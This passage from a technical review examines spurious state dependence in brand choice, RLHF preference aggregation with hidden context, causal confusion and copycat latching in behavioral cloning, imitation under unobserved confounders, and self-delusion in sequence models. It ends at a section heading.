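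These small figures depend on the model, which leaves out prices, gives every household the same strength of habit for a given brand, and treats the remaining shocks as independent over time. It also sets the habit for Heinz to zero. With four brands, this is an assumption that the data could have been used to test, although Aguirregabiria and Carro call it a normalisation. The test would compare a household's odds of choosing Heinz over Hunt's after buying Heinz with its odds after buying Del Monte. The low figure for Heinz, which makes up two-thirds of purchases, partly reflects this assumption.

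Their simulations show how much leaving out tastes altogether can bias the estimate. They generated four choices for each of 1,000 people from a model with two actions and a true coefficient of 1.0 on the last choice. Ignoring differences between people raised the average estimate to 1.41 when there were two types of people, and to 3.25 when tastes varied widely. With the same wide variation and a true coefficient of −1.0, meaning that people tended to avoid what they had just chosen, the average estimate was +1.72, which would have led an analyst to conclude that people tended to repeat their last choice.

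Other studies find more inertia. Dubé, Hitsch and Rossi (2010), in *State dependence and alternative explanations for consumer inertia*, report that inertia in packaged goods remains after flexible controls for taste and does not come from correlated taste shocks. They then test whether consumers grow loyal to what they have used, avoid the effort of searching among alternatives, or are still learning which brand suits them. The data fit loyalty but not search or learning, and they find that the three explanations lead to different equilibrium prices.

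The disagreement may come from the products, but the methods also differ. Aguirregabiria and Carro contrast their result with earlier work, including Keane's 1997 study, that used similar models and data but assumed a particular form for the distribution of tastes. If that form is wrong, some of the error ends up in the estimate of habit. That estimate can also be biased when a model mishandles the first recorded purchase, a problem that Simonov, Dubé and colleagues (2019) examine in *State-Dependent Demand Estimation with Initial Conditions Correction*.

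A forced switch avoids much of this dependence on the model. In *Identifying State Dependence in Brand Choice*, the study behind their column, Levine and Seiler used hurricanes to observe forced switches. People stock up on bottled water before a hurricane, some brands sell out, and households buy brands they would not normally choose. Loyalty fell sharply during the stockout weeks. If buying a brand made people like it, some of these households should have kept buying the substitute, but purchases immediately returned to their pre-hurricane path. Levine and Seiler could not reject the hypothesis of no state dependence.

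This is the closest evidence here to the test of forcing everyone to take action 1 once, and the result is what we would expect from lasting tastes. It does not rule out a small effect. People may not form a habit from water they bought for an emergency, and bottled water may be unusually easy to switch back from. Still, together with the ketchup estimates, it makes a large repetition bonus for everyday groceries hard to accept unless the analyst has allowed for differences in taste.

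### Preference learning with hidden context

If the analyst of the two-type population had left the last action out of the state, the fitted reward would contain no repetition bonus. It would instead be equal for the two actions, because each gets half of the choices, even though every person strongly prefers one of them. The same kind of averaging occurs in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method for training chatbots in which annotators compare pairs of responses and developers fit one reward to all the comparisons. Developers usually fit it with the Bradley–Terry model, which is the softmax rule for two options.

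In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects annotators' judgements but is not an input to the reward model, such as who the annotator is. They prove that when all pairs are compared equally often, the fitted reward ranks responses by Borda count, the average share of comparisons each response wins against the others. In their hypothetical example, a college-admissions chatbot collects feedback mostly from high-income students, who would rather not read about a grant for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less, even though the information matters far more to low-income students than it bothers the rest.

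Each comparison counts the same however strongly the annotator feels. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) gives an example in which 70% of users value a response at 1, compared with 0 for the alternative, and the other 30% value it at −M. If M is 10, the average utility is −2.3, but the response wins 51% of comparisons, so its fitted utility is slightly above zero. Raising M to 1,000 hardly changes the fitted utility, because the 30% already reject the response almost every time.

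They propose fitting the reward so that it agrees with as many individual comparisons as possible. This recovers the ranking by average utility if tastes are distributed symmetrically around the average. With simulated users modelled on real people, it reduced disagreement with the population's average preferences from 12% to 8%. It would not help in the 70–30 example, where tastes are lopsided and most comparisons still favour the wrong response.

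More pairwise comparisons would not solve the general problem either, since Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from such comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. The review *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a related result that identifying annotator types requires rankings of at least three responses. Another option is to record how long annotators take to choose, since people tend to decide faster when they feel strongly. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) presents an estimator that uses these times to recover the average preference, provided that its linear model of tastes and its model of decision time are correct.

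Hidden context can also be the criterion used for a judgement, rather than a difference between people. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on a dataset in which annotators judged half of the pairs by helpfulness and half by harmlessness, with no indication of which criterion applied to each pair. They tested the models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer. The model trained on both halves scored the harmful answer higher than a safe one in 25% of cases, compared with 4% for a model trained only on the harmlessness judgements. Discarding the helpfulness judgements did not solve the problem, however, because the harmlessness model was no better than chance at identifying the more helpful answers to ordinary prompts.

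As in the two-type population, one reward has to fit people, or purposes, that call for different ones. The parallel ends there because the usual preference model has no time dimension. An annotator's previous answer is not part of the state and does not change the next pair shown, so the model cannot attribute an effect to past choices. The distortion is in how the reward weighs different people. If developers record which annotator made each comparison, they can use repeated answers to learn about that person's tastes, much as economists use a household's purchase history.

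If we knew everyone's tastes, we could tell whether past choices cause later ones, but we would still have to decide which single reward a chatbot should have. The statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) lists an average utility, separate utilities for subgroups or individuals, and a robust aggregate as possible goals. Choosing among them is partly a decision about whose preferences should count and by how much.

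## Causal confusion in behavioral cloning

Behavioral cloning infers no reward, but it can still produce a policy that repeats its previous action because the expert's successive actions were correlated. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives an example in which two neural networks learn to drive from the same recordings. The first receives images of the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The second receives the same images with the dashboard masked. Both fit the driver's recorded actions closely. When the networks control the car, the second drives well, but the first brakes only when the brake light is already on.

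De Haan and colleagues define causal confusion as the failure of a cloned policy that misidentifies the causes of the demonstrator's actions. They call an input a nuisance variable if it is correlated with the action but doesn't affect it. The brake light is a nuisance variable because the driver brakes for pedestrians, not for the light. In the recordings, the light usually matches the driver's braking, since a pedestrian who made the driver brake a moment ago is usually still in the road. Once the policy is driving, its own actions control the light, so the light no longer reliably matches what the driver would do. This is an example of covariate shift, a difference between the inputs in training and the inputs in use.

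An extra input can make a policy more accurate on recordings and worse on the road, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a pedestrian is in the road half of the time, and this changes at one time step in 20. The driver brakes exactly when someone is there, so the light, which shows the driver's last action, matches the correct action 95% of the time. The network recognises pedestrians correctly in only 90% of images. When the light and the network's output for the image disagree, the light is more likely to be right, so the most accurate rule on the recordings is to always follow the light. A network without the light as an input is right in 90% of recorded frames, and it is equally accurate on the road. The policy that follows the light repeats its first action forever on the road and is right only half of the time. As in Heckman's employment forecasts, the last action is a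 usable stand-in only while conditions stay as they were in the data.

### Adding the previous action to the input

De Haan and colleagues tested the idea on five tasks: driving an underpowered car up a hill (MountainCar), controlling a simulated one-legged robot (Hopper), and playing the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. The demonstrations came from programs trained by reinforcement learning. In one version of each task, they added the demonstrator's previous action to the input, as an extra number in the state or a digit drawn on the game screen. In the control version, they replaced the extra number with random noise or left the screen unchanged.

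All the policies predicted held-out actions almost perfectly. In the control version, their rewards approached the demonstrator's as the number of demonstrations grew. Policies that also received the previous action needed many more demonstrations to earn the same reward, or never earned it. In Pong, the extra input lowered both the prediction error on held-out data and the score.

De Haan and colleagues found the same pattern in earlier work by Wang and colleagues, who had trained policies to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. Adding the car's past positions to the input improved predictions of held-out actions. But the car covered a little over half the distance it did without them, needed more than twice as many interventions and had nearly twice as many collisions.

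### Searching over causal graphs

The remedy that de Haan and colleagues propose has two stages. The first trains a policy for every hypothesis about which inputs are causes. A hypothesis is a list G of ones and zeros, one for each input, so n inputs give 2ⁿ hypotheses. A single network covers all of them:

π_G(x) = f(x ⊙ G, G)

The product x ⊙ G zeroes every input that G excludes. During training, the researchers draw G at random for each example, so the network learns to act on any subset of the inputs.

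The second stage chooses among these policies by intervention. In one version, the learner runs a policy for an episode, records the total reward, and fits a linear regression of reward on which inputs the policy used. With 30 inputs there are over a billion possible subsets, but the regression has only 31 coefficients. The learner then tries subsets with higher predicted reward more often. In the other version, the learner collects states where the candidate policies disagree most, asks the demonstrator what to do there, and keeps the policy that best matches the answers.

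In MountainCar and Hopper, running the policies for tens of episodes recovered most of the lost reward and identified the true causes. Generative adversarial imitation learning, which trains a policy until a classifier can't tell its behaviour from the demonstrator's, needed about 1,500 episodes to do as well in Hopper. For the games, each screen was first compressed into 30 or 50 numbers. In Pong and UpNDown, the method matched the control policies that used the same compressed screens, and in Enduro it improved on the confused policy. Asking the demonstrator helped in MountainCar and Hopper but not in the games.

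The method also needs each input to represent one thing. Mixing MountainCar's three inputs by a fixed rotation lowered the score from −137 to −145 when the method used trial episodes, and from −140 to −165 when it used questions to the demonstrator.

"Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning" also tries to identify the causes from the MountainCar recordings alone. Its criterion is that a cause should help predict the action even when the previous state and action are known. The two true causes added only 0.013 and 0.019 bits, less than the 0.027 bits added by the nuisance variable. The criterion fails because the previous state and action already determine the present state, so a true cause has nothing to add.

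### The copycat problem

Only some causal confusion involves time. *GABRIL* (2025) uses human gaze data to keep a policy from relying on irrelevant parts of an image, but it doesn't address confusion between past and present actions. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) focuses on confusion between past and present actions, which Wen, Lin and colleagues call the copycat problem.

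A single camera image doesn't show how fast other cars are moving, so engineers often give a policy several recent images. Those images also reveal what the demonstrator just did. Suppose the demonstrator waits at a red light and drives off when it turns green. A policy that always repeats the last action matches the demonstrator at every step except the one when the car starts moving, but when the policy controls the car, it never drives off. Wen and colleagues expect this failure when successive actions are strongly correlated and the policy's inputs reveal the previous action. Other researchers call this behaviour latching.

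One experiment used six simulated robots. The demonstrators had full information, but the cloned policies saw only joint positions from the two latest time steps. A separate network then predicted each action from the previous nine. For all six robots, it predicted the clones' actions more accurately than the demonstrators'. For one robot, Hopper, its error on the clones' actions was about one-eighth as large. This is weaker evidence than it seems that the clones were copying their own previous actions, because a robot that has stopped moving produces predictable actions whatever made it stop.

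To discourage copying, Wen and colleagues split the policy into an encoder, which turns the inputs into features e_t, and a decoder, which predicts the action a_t from them. They train an adversary network to predict the previous action a_{t−1} from the features, and train the encoder to prevent this. Removing all information about the previous action would also remove much of what the decoder needs, because the two actions are so similar. They therefore give the adversary a_t as well, and train the encoder to maximise the entropy H(a_{t−1} | e_t, a_t). This objective discourages the encoder from keeping only the information about a_{t−1} that a_t doesn't already provide. A further penalty limits the total information in the features.

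| Robot | One time step | Two time steps | Two, with adversary and penalty | Demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,300 | 1,750 | 2,150 | 2,348 |
| HalfCheetah | −38 | 820 | 1,250 | 1,336 |
| Hopper | 275 | 293 | 1,086 | 1,780 |
| Humanoid | 587 | 565 | 671 | 4,963 |
| Reacher | −79 | −64 | −54 | −10 |
| Walker2d | 363 | 592 | 1,296 | 2,428 |

The method improved the average reward for every robot. In Hopper, the adversary without the penalty raised the error in predicting held-out actions about tenfold, yet more than doubled the reward. In the table, a second time step usually helped even without the remedy, so copying reduced the benefit of the extra information here but did not outweigh it. De Haan and colleagues' method, with 100 trial interactions, scored below plain two-step cloning on all four robots it could handle. Wen and colleagues attribute this to the method's need for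 inputs that each represent one thing.

### Predicting only the change

The adversarial method did not significantly improve performance when the inputs were images. *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (Chuang, Yang et al., 2022) uses two networks instead. The first takes the recent images and predicts the change in action, a_t − a_{t−1}. Since the demonstrator's action usually changes little, this network has to detect the events that make the demonstrator act differently. The second network takes the current image and the first network's internal features, and outputs the action. During training, the second network's errors are not used to update the first, because that could lead it to encode the previous action in its features again.

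Chuang and colleagues tested this in the driving simulator CARLA, on 25 routes in four kinds of weather. In dense traffic in the training town, a policy given only the current image completed 13 runs on average. Plain cloning from recent images completed 34, the adversarial method 31 and the new method 52. DAgger, in which the demonstrator labels states the learner reaches, completed 43 even with 150,000 labels.

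They then took moments when the car was moving and the policy had chosen to keep going, and replaced all the past images with copies of the current one, so that the car appeared stationary. The plain policy switched to stopping in 41% of these cases, and the new one in 16%.

One of their checks casts doubt on this explanation. When they trained the first network to predict the previous action itself, the policy still completed 47 runs, even though that target should have filled the features with the information the method is meant to remove. Most of the gain from 34 to 52 may therefore come from using two separately trained networks, and predicting the change may add only a little.

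### Later tests in driving and flight

In ordinary driving data, a car's past largely determines where it goes next, so a planner can score well by extending the car's recent path. Zhou, Shi and Li (2025), in *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner*, kept the first second of 3,888 real Waymo driving scenes and changed the car's destination, producing a new set of about 9,100 scenes. In simulation, the planner they tested completed 51% of the original scenes but only 21% of the new set.

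The drop overstates how much the planner copies, because the planner predicts six paths and takes the most likely one without knowing the destination. It would miss many of the new destinations even if it copied nothing. When Zhou and colleagues chose the path closest to the destination instead, completion rose to 31%. Adding reinforcement learning raised it to 50%, but collisions rose from 16% to 22% and departures from the road from 9% to 27%. The combined planner also received the destination as an input, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of reinforcement learning.

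A drone experiment in *Aero-VPA* (2026) gives more direct evidence of copying past actions. The cloned policy agreed with the demonstrator's choice of manoeuvre in 98% of held-out frames but completed none of its 60 missions. The researchers replaced one input at a time with its value from another frame. Replacing the past action changed the commanded velocity by 0.85 metres per second, while replacing the image or the goal changed it by only 0.01. A version without the past action as an input still crashed in 70% of its missions, so removing that input was not enough to fix the policy.

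### Is it confounding?

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, argue that the examples given by de Haan and colleagues contain no true confounder. De Haan and colleagues used that word for the previous state and action, which influence all the current inputs, including the nuisance variables. But the learner sees everything that influenced the demonstrator's actions. If s is the complete input, then P(a | s) = P(a | do(s)), and unlimited data would lead a flexible learner to the demonstrator's policy. Swamy and colleagues agree, and contrast these examples with their own setting, in which the wind is not recorded. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (2022) likewise treats de Haan and colleagues' work as a study of covariate shift rather than missing information.

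Part of the disagreement is about which input counts as the cause under study. In the driving example, the driver brakes 95% of the time when the brake light is on, but would brake only 50% of the time if someone switched the light on at random moments. The light taken alone is therefore confounded with braking, because the pedestrian affects both. But this confounder is observed, since the pedestrian is in the recorded image. Once we know whether a pedestrian is there, the light doesn't help predict whether the driver will brake.

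Spencer and colleagues explain the failure by feedback, since a policy's mistakes change the inputs it sees next. If a clone errs on a share ε of the demonstrator's states, a task of T steps should produce about Tε errors. In the worst case, one error takes the clone somewhere unfamiliar and it keeps making mistakes, so the bound grows to T²ε. With ε at 0.1% and 100 steps, that is 10 errors instead of 0.1. They distinguish three regimes:

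- In the easy regime, the model can represent the demonstrator's policy, and enough data bring ε to zero.
- The hard regime combines a model that can't represent that policy with states that the learner reaches and the demonstrator never visited. Here the learner needs to ask the demonstrator for help.
- In the "Goldilocks" regime the model is also too limited, but the learner visits no state more than C times as often as the demonstrator did. For errors counted step by step, plain cloning then has a bound of TCε, or 0.5 in this example if C is 5.

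For the Goldilocks regime, "Feedback in Imitation Learning" proposes running the policy in a simulator and giving more weight to recorded states that the policy visits more often than the demonstrator did. With accurate weights, this reduces the bound to order Tε without querying the demonstrator again. In the driving example, a policy that never brakes encounters a pedestrian with the light off in half of its frames, compared with 2.5% of the driver's. Weighting those recorded frames 20 times as heavily makes the image a better predictor of braking than the light.

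They also found that plain cloning from 25 demonstrations came close to the demonstrator's performance on nearly all of seven standard control tasks. They report reasonable results from repeating de Haan and colleagues' experiments with stronger optimisation and different models.

In practice, nobody has unlimited data or a perfectly flexible model. In 200 frames of the driving example, only about ten distinguish following the light from watching for pedestrians, so both rules fit almost equally well and training does little to favor the causal one. An intervention can quickly show which rule is causal. This is a good argument for de Haan and colleagues' remedy, but not knowing the causal rule is different from having an unobserved confounder. Some of their policies caught up when trained on many more demonstrations, as we would expect if the inputs included every relevant variable.

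### A test that separates the cases

A useful test is whether unlimited data and a flexible model would remove the error using only the recorded inputs. The data must cover the situations the policy will meet. If the light were on in exactly the frames that showed the pedestrian, no amount of such data could show which one mattered, even though both were recorded.

If the answer is yes, the problem is a shortage of data or a limited model. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives conditions, including the absence of unobserved confounding, under which cloning can match the demonstrator's performance, and an example where cloning fails without them. The answer is no for the quadcopter flown in an unrecorded wind. *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift* (2026) describes another such case, where an earlier measurement partly reflects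 a hidden context that is also correlated with the current state. Adding that measurement to the input improves the prediction of the demonstrator's action but does not show how the action would change if someone set the state.

A small change to the driving example makes the pedestrian an unobserved confounder. Suppose the network reads every image perfectly, but fog makes the image itself wrong about pedestrians 10% of the time, while the driver sees them clearly. The clone again does best on the recordings by following the light, scores 95%, and repeats its first action on the road. This time a better network and more data would not help, because the errors are in the images themselves. Reweighting wouldn't help either, because the driver brakes in only 32% of the recorded frames where the image shows a pedestrian and the light is off, and giving all those frames more weight leaves that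 share unchanged.

More data would help in the original experiments of de Haan and colleagues, but it is less clear whether it would in later copycat benchmarks. The demonstrators for Wen and colleagues' robots had information on external forces that the clones lacked. In CARLA, the demonstrator is a program that knows the positions and speeds of other vehicles and pedestrians, some of which the camera may not show. Some latching in these tests may therefore come from hidden context.

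Compounding errors may not account for all the failures of cloned policies. *Behavioral Cloning Mystery* (2026) reports that policies that chose each action from the current state almost always failed, while policies that committed to 25 actions at a time did much better. This could be because choosing less often gives errors fewer chances to compound, but a policy that chose single actions with random delays also performed well. The gap between single-action and 25-action policies narrowed when the data were altered to make actions depend less on anything before the current state. This suggests that the recorded state omitted part of what the demonstrators were responding to.

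## Information the demonstrator has and the learner lacks

When a demonstrator responds to something nobody recorded, a learner cannot copy the demonstrator's rule, because one of the rule's inputs is missing from the data. The learner may still be able to perform as well as the demonstrator, depending on what else the missing input affects. Zhang and colleagues show how to test whether it can, using only a causal graph.

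"Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders" gives an example based on drone recordings of motorway traffic. Each driver chooses an action X based on the speed and position of the car in front, Z, and its tail light, L. The drone films from above, so it records X and Z but not L. As is normal in imitation learning, the data also omit the outcome Y, which is how well the driver did. The driver's performance is imitable if the recorded data determine a policy that gives Y the same distribution as the driver's own choices did, in every model that fits the causal graph.

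The first step of the test is to delete the arrows that leave X. Any path that still connects X to Y creates correlation that is not an effect of X. The second step is to look for a set of recorded inputs that blocks all of these paths, so that X and Y would be unrelated once those inputs were known. If such a set exists, the learner should choose each action as often as the driver did at each value of those inputs. If not, no policy can guarantee the driver's performance. Zhang and colleagues call this the π-backdoor criterion and prove that it is necessary and sufficient.

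Imitation fails in this graph if the tail light L affects both the driver's action X and the result Y, because L is not recorded and the path X ← L → Y stays open. In a numerical version, every variable is 0 or 1, the light is on half of the time regardless of the observed variable Z, and each combination of Z and L has one right action. The driver always takes that action and scores 1. Every policy based only on Z scores 0.5, including a clone that reproduces the recorded frequencies perfectly.

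The graph passes if the light affects the result only through its influence on the driver. The result then depends only on X and Z, so a learner that chooses each action as often as the driver did at each value of Z will do equally well. A graph can also pass when the recorded inputs account for the missing one. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2022) describes a driver who hears car horns that are not recorded in the dataset. If cameras show the cars in front, behind and to the side, and those cars determine when a horn sounds, the learner does not need the sound. Without the side cameras, the learner again scores 0.5.

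Giving the learner more inputs can make its imitation worse. In a simulation based on real motorway data, Zhang and colleagues also recorded whether a car on the left braked. Its braking depended on the tail light and the weather, and the weather also affected the result. Among moments when the left-hand car braked equally hard, the light and the weather are correlated, so using the braking as an input opens a new path between action and result. The learner that left it out matched the driver's distribution of results almost exactly, at a distance of 0.002. The learner that used every input was off by 0.29, and unlimited data would not have closed that gap.

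### Several decisions in a row

With more than one decision, the learner's early mistakes can change the inputs to its later choices. To handle this, Kumor and colleagues work backwards from the last action. They apply the criterion to that action, replace the demonstrator's rule for it with the learner's in the graph, and then move to the action before it. An earlier action also passes if it no longer affects the result once the learner's later rules are in place. They prove that this sequential criterion is also necessary and sufficient, and give an algorithm that finds suitable inputs without trying every combination.

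One of their graphs fits this invented case. A patient has one of two infections, depending on where they have travelled. A doctor asks about the travel and prescribes the matching drug, but nobody records the conversation. A laboratory then identifies the infection. At the second visit, the doctor renews whatever drug the chart lists, and recovery depends only on whether this second prescription suits the infection.

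In the log, the second prescription always agrees with both the chart and the laboratory result. The learner has to guess at the first visit and is wrong half of the time. If it has learned to renew the drug on the chart, it repeats its mistake and half of the patients don't recover. All of them recover if it has learned to follow the laboratory result, which is the input that the sequential criterion selects. If that result arrived only after the second visit, the graph would fail the criterion and no policy could match the doctor.

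The chart causes the doctor's second prescription, so a method that finds the true causes of the demonstrator's actions, as de Haan and colleagues tried to do, would choose the chart and fail. Their approach suits a learner that sees all of the demonstrator's inputs. When the learner is missing an input, the best substitute may be a variable the demonstrator never used.

A failed test means that the learner would fall short of the demonstrator in at least one model with that graph, but not necessarily in most. Kumor and colleagues generated 10,000 random models for each of several graphs. In one graph, where a later action can repair an earlier mistake, the average gap between the demonstrator's and the learner's expected result was 0.04% when the learner used the inputs that the criterion selects, 0.27% with the demonstrator's own recorded inputs, and 0.26% with all available inputs. In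 a graph that fails the test, the average gap for cloning was 0.19%. The scores of 0.5 come from models that the researchers built to expose the problem.

### Causes that operate only in some circumstances

A causal graph has an arrow from one variable to another if the first ever influences the second, even if it often doesn't. *Causal Imitability Under Context-Specific Independence Relations* (Jamshidi, Akbari and Kiyavash, 2023) considers a driver who obeys a speed limit that the dataset leaves out. In heavy traffic the limit doesn't affect the driver's speed, so a learner could match the driver there, even though the graph alone doesn't show that this is possible.

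Their method labels each arrow with the circumstances in which it disappears, draws a separate graph for each circumstance, and applies the criterion to each graph. Every graph must pass, so the learner still cannot match the driver's performance if it must also drive in light traffic. If the limit instead affected the driver's speed in light traffic but had no direct effect on the result, it would never directly influence speed and result in the same circumstance. Both graphs would then pass, even though the combined graph fails.

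This extra information makes the question harder to answer. Jamshidi and colleagues prove that deciding it is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large graph. Passing in every circumstance is always necessary, but they show that it is sufficient only when no other variable influences the variables that define the circumstances.

Data on the consequences of the demonstrator's actions can help when the graph alone doesn't guarantee that imitation will succeed. Suppose a company sets prices in response to demand, which is not recorded, and prices affect profit only through sales. In a recession, the company ignores demand when it sets prices, so the recession data show how prices affect sales. If the learner can use this to find a pricing rule that reproduces the recorded distribution of sales, profits will match as well. Such a rule may not exist, and if it does, it may differ from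 the company's own. Jamshidi and colleagues tested a method that combines this idea with separate graphs on a more complicated version of the problem. It earned an average of 1.358, compared with 1.367 for the demonstrator and about 1.19 for two simpler forms of cloning.

### Inferring the context from history

These criteria count a wrong first decision against the learner if it affects the result. In a long task, the learner may only need to match the demonstrator eventually. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* studies the case of a fixed type, which it calls the context c. It aims for the learner's average reward per step to approach the demonstrator's as the episode gets longer. Early mistakes then don't affect the long-run average, provided the learner can recover from them.

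When a learner uses the history so far to identify the context, its own actions in that history are not evidence about the context in the way the demonstrator's were. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. The demonstrator knows where the prize is and always opens that box, so in the recordings the opened box always contains the prize. A learner that doesn't know where the prize is picks a box at random. A model of the recordings then predicts the prize with certainty, whichever box the learner picked, although the true probability is one half.

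Ortega and colleagues call this error self-delusion. Their remedy is to treat the learner's own actions as interventions, which amounts to using a different formula for the probability of each context. If the demonstrator produced the history h_t, Bayes' rule gives

P(c | h_t) ∝ p(c) Π_{i<t} π_E(a_i | s_i, c) p(s_{i+1} | s_i, a_i, c)

where π_E is the demonstrator's policy and the product runs over all earlier steps. The factor π_E(a_i | s_i, c) is there because the demonstrator's choice depended on the context, so the choice is evidence about it.

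If the learner produced the history, its own policy π(a_i | h_i) takes the place of that factor. The learner doesn't know c, so this probability is the same for every context and cancels when we scale the probabilities to add up to one:

P(c | do(a_1), …, do(a_{t−1}), s_1, …, s_t) ∝ p(c) Π_{i<t} p(s_{i+1} | s_i, a_i, c)

The learner can still learn about the context from the consequences of its actions, but not from the fact that it took them.

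Both formulas give a policy by averaging the demonstrator's action probabilities over contexts, Σ_c P(c | h_t) π_E(a | s_t, c). With the first formula, this average equals how often demonstrators took each action after that history. Behavioral cloning on the full history would therefore learn this policy even with unlimited data and an arbitrarily flexible model, so the error differs from causal confusion, which comes from a shortage of data or model capacity. With the second formula, the policy is equivalent to Thompson sampling, a standard strategy for learning by trial and error, which here means drawing a context at random from the current probabilities and acting as the demonstrator would in it.

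The same problem can arise in text. Ortega and colleagues open with an imagined conversation in which a fast-food chatbot says that cheeseburgers are on the menu. The customer corrects this to tacos and the chatbot agrees, but it says cheeseburgers again the next time the customer asks. Much of the text that a language model learns from was written by people who knew the facts they were stating. If the model treats its own output as if such a person had written it, it will use its guesses as evidence that those guesses are correct. Ortega and colleagues report no experiment with a language model, and they note that the effect should be small where the rest of the conversation reveals the relevant facts.

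### Five arms

A bandit problem shows when self-delusion lasts and when feedback corrects it. The version in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* has five arms, one of which is drawn at random to be correct for the whole episode. The correct arm gives positive feedback and the others give negative feedback, except that with probability ε_obs the feedback is reversed. The demonstrator knows the correct arm and pulls it with probability 1 − ε_exp, and otherwise pulls one of the other four at random.

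Suppose the demonstrator's error rate ε_exp is 0.1, so it pulls the correct arm with probability 0.9 and each wrong arm with probability 0.025. If we see the demonstrator pull arm 3, the odds that arm 3 is correct rather than any one other arm go up by a factor of 0.9/0.025 = 36. A learner that counts its own pulls as evidence makes the same adjustment after every pull, including a first pull that it chose at random.

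Negative feedback has to offset that factor of 36. If feedback is wrong 30% of the time, one negative signal multiplies the odds that the pulled arm is correct by only 0.3/0.7, or 3/7. After pulling a wrong arm once and receiving one negative signal, the learner puts the odds for that arm against any other arm at 36 × 3/7, or about 15, and the probability that it is correct at 79%. A learner that treats the pull as an intervention applies only the 3/7 and lowers the arm's probability from 20% to about 10%.

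The table shows the average change in the log-odds of a wrong arm against the correct one each time the learner pulls that arm. It uses log-odds because adding logarithms over many pulls is easier than multiplying odds.

| | Feedback wrong 30% of the time | Feedback wrong 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| From the pull itself, if it counts as evidence | +3.58 | +3.58 |
| From the feedback | −0.34 | −4.50 |
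| Total, counting pulls as evidence | +3.24 | −0.92 |
| Total, treating pulls as interventions | −0.34 | −4.50 |

A learner that counts its own pulls as evidence becomes more confident in a wrong arm with each pull if the feedback is unreliable, but gives the arm up if the feedback is very reliable. A learner that treats its pulls as interventions moves away from the wrong arm in both cases, though more slowly when the feedback is unreliable.

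For K arms, counting pulls as evidence leads the learner away from a wrong arm only if

(1 − 2ε_obs) ln[(1 − ε_obs)/ε_obs] > ln[(K − 1)(1 − ε_exp)/ε_exp]

The left side measures how informative the feedback is, and the right side measures the false evidence from the learner's own pull. With five arms and a demonstrator who errs 10% of the time, the two sides are equal when about 2.3% of signals are wrong. In practice the learner occasionally pulls other arms, including the correct one, which raises the boundary to about 3%. The learner eventually finds the correct arm if fewer signals than this are wrong, but can otherwise stay on a wrong arm indefinitely.

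"Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts" found such abrupt changes experimentally and calls them phase transitions. It compared the two learners at many combinations of ε_exp and ε_obs, running each for 2,000 steps and averaging over 100 trials. Both learners knew the probabilities in the problem and differed only in whether they counted their own pulls as evidence. With probability ε_exp, each learner pulled an arm other than the one it had chosen, to ensure exploration.

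The learner that treated its pulls as interventions matched the demonstrator whenever feedback carried any information, that is, unless exactly half of the signals were wrong. The other learner matched the demonstrator in some settings and failed in others, and a slight change in either error rate could change the outcome. In one failing case, it picked an arm at random and kept pulling it, and was right in only a fifth of episodes even after 2,000 steps of feedback.

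It succeeded over a wider range of feedback quality when the demonstrator made more mistakes, because a careless demonstrator's pull is weaker evidence. If the demonstrator errs 30% of the time, the factor of 36 in the inequality falls to about 9, and the two sides are equal when about 7% of signals are wrong. A learner is therefore most likely to latch when trained on a nearly perfect demonstrator.

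Ortega and colleagues used a bandit whose demonstrator chose the best of five arms 60% of the time, so the factor is 6. They printed three runs of 20 pulls for each method. Two of the three learners that counted their own pulls as evidence settled on a wrong arm, while all three that treated them as interventions were mostly pulling the best arm by the end. Three runs per method are weak evidence, but the calculation for this bandit also predicts latching, with an average change of about +1.2 per pull of a wrong arm.

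### The link to spurious state dependence

Latching happens when a learner applies spurious state dependence to its own actions. In the earlier population of two types, P(a_t = 1 | a_{t−1} = 1) is 0.82, but P(a_t = 1 | do(a_{t−1} = 1)) is 0.50. The right forecast for people who chose action 1 themselves is 0.82, because their choice is evidence of their type. Heckman could use each woman's earlier choices to judge her hidden propensity to work for the same reason. For a learner that has just taken action 1 without knowing the type, the right forecast is 0.50, because its action doesn't change the probability of either type.

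A learner that treats actions as interventions still accounts for their effects. If a year of work teaches a skill and the recorded state includes that skill, the learner conditions on it through s_t. It keeps true state dependence and discards only the part of the correlation that came from the demonstrators' knowledge of their own types.

Sometimes, however, a learner should treat its own last action as if a demonstrator had chosen it. Suppose two drugs work equally well, but only if the patient takes the same one throughout. Half of the doctors always prescribe the first drug and half always prescribe the second. A learner that counts its own first prescription as evidence about which kind of doctor to imitate will renew it, and its patients will do as well as the doctors' patients. A learner that treats the prescription as an intervention will choose at random again at the second visit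 and switch drugs half of the time.

Here, Kumor and colleagues' criterion correctly has the learner copy how the second prescription depends on the first. The doctors' preference affects only their prescriptions, so a learner that produces the same sequences equally often gets the same results. More generally, if the context affects neither the transitions nor the reward, cloning the demonstrators' actions from the full history reproduces their distribution of trajectories exactly. Repeating an arbitrary first choice is then harmless and sometimes necessary, whereas in the bandit it is harmful because the context determines which arm gives the reward.

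How a learner should use past actions therefore depends on whether the hidden variable affects outcomes directly. An analyst who sees only actions cannot tell whether it does, because the bandit's demonstrators and the doctors both repeat their actions.

### Running at a hidden speed

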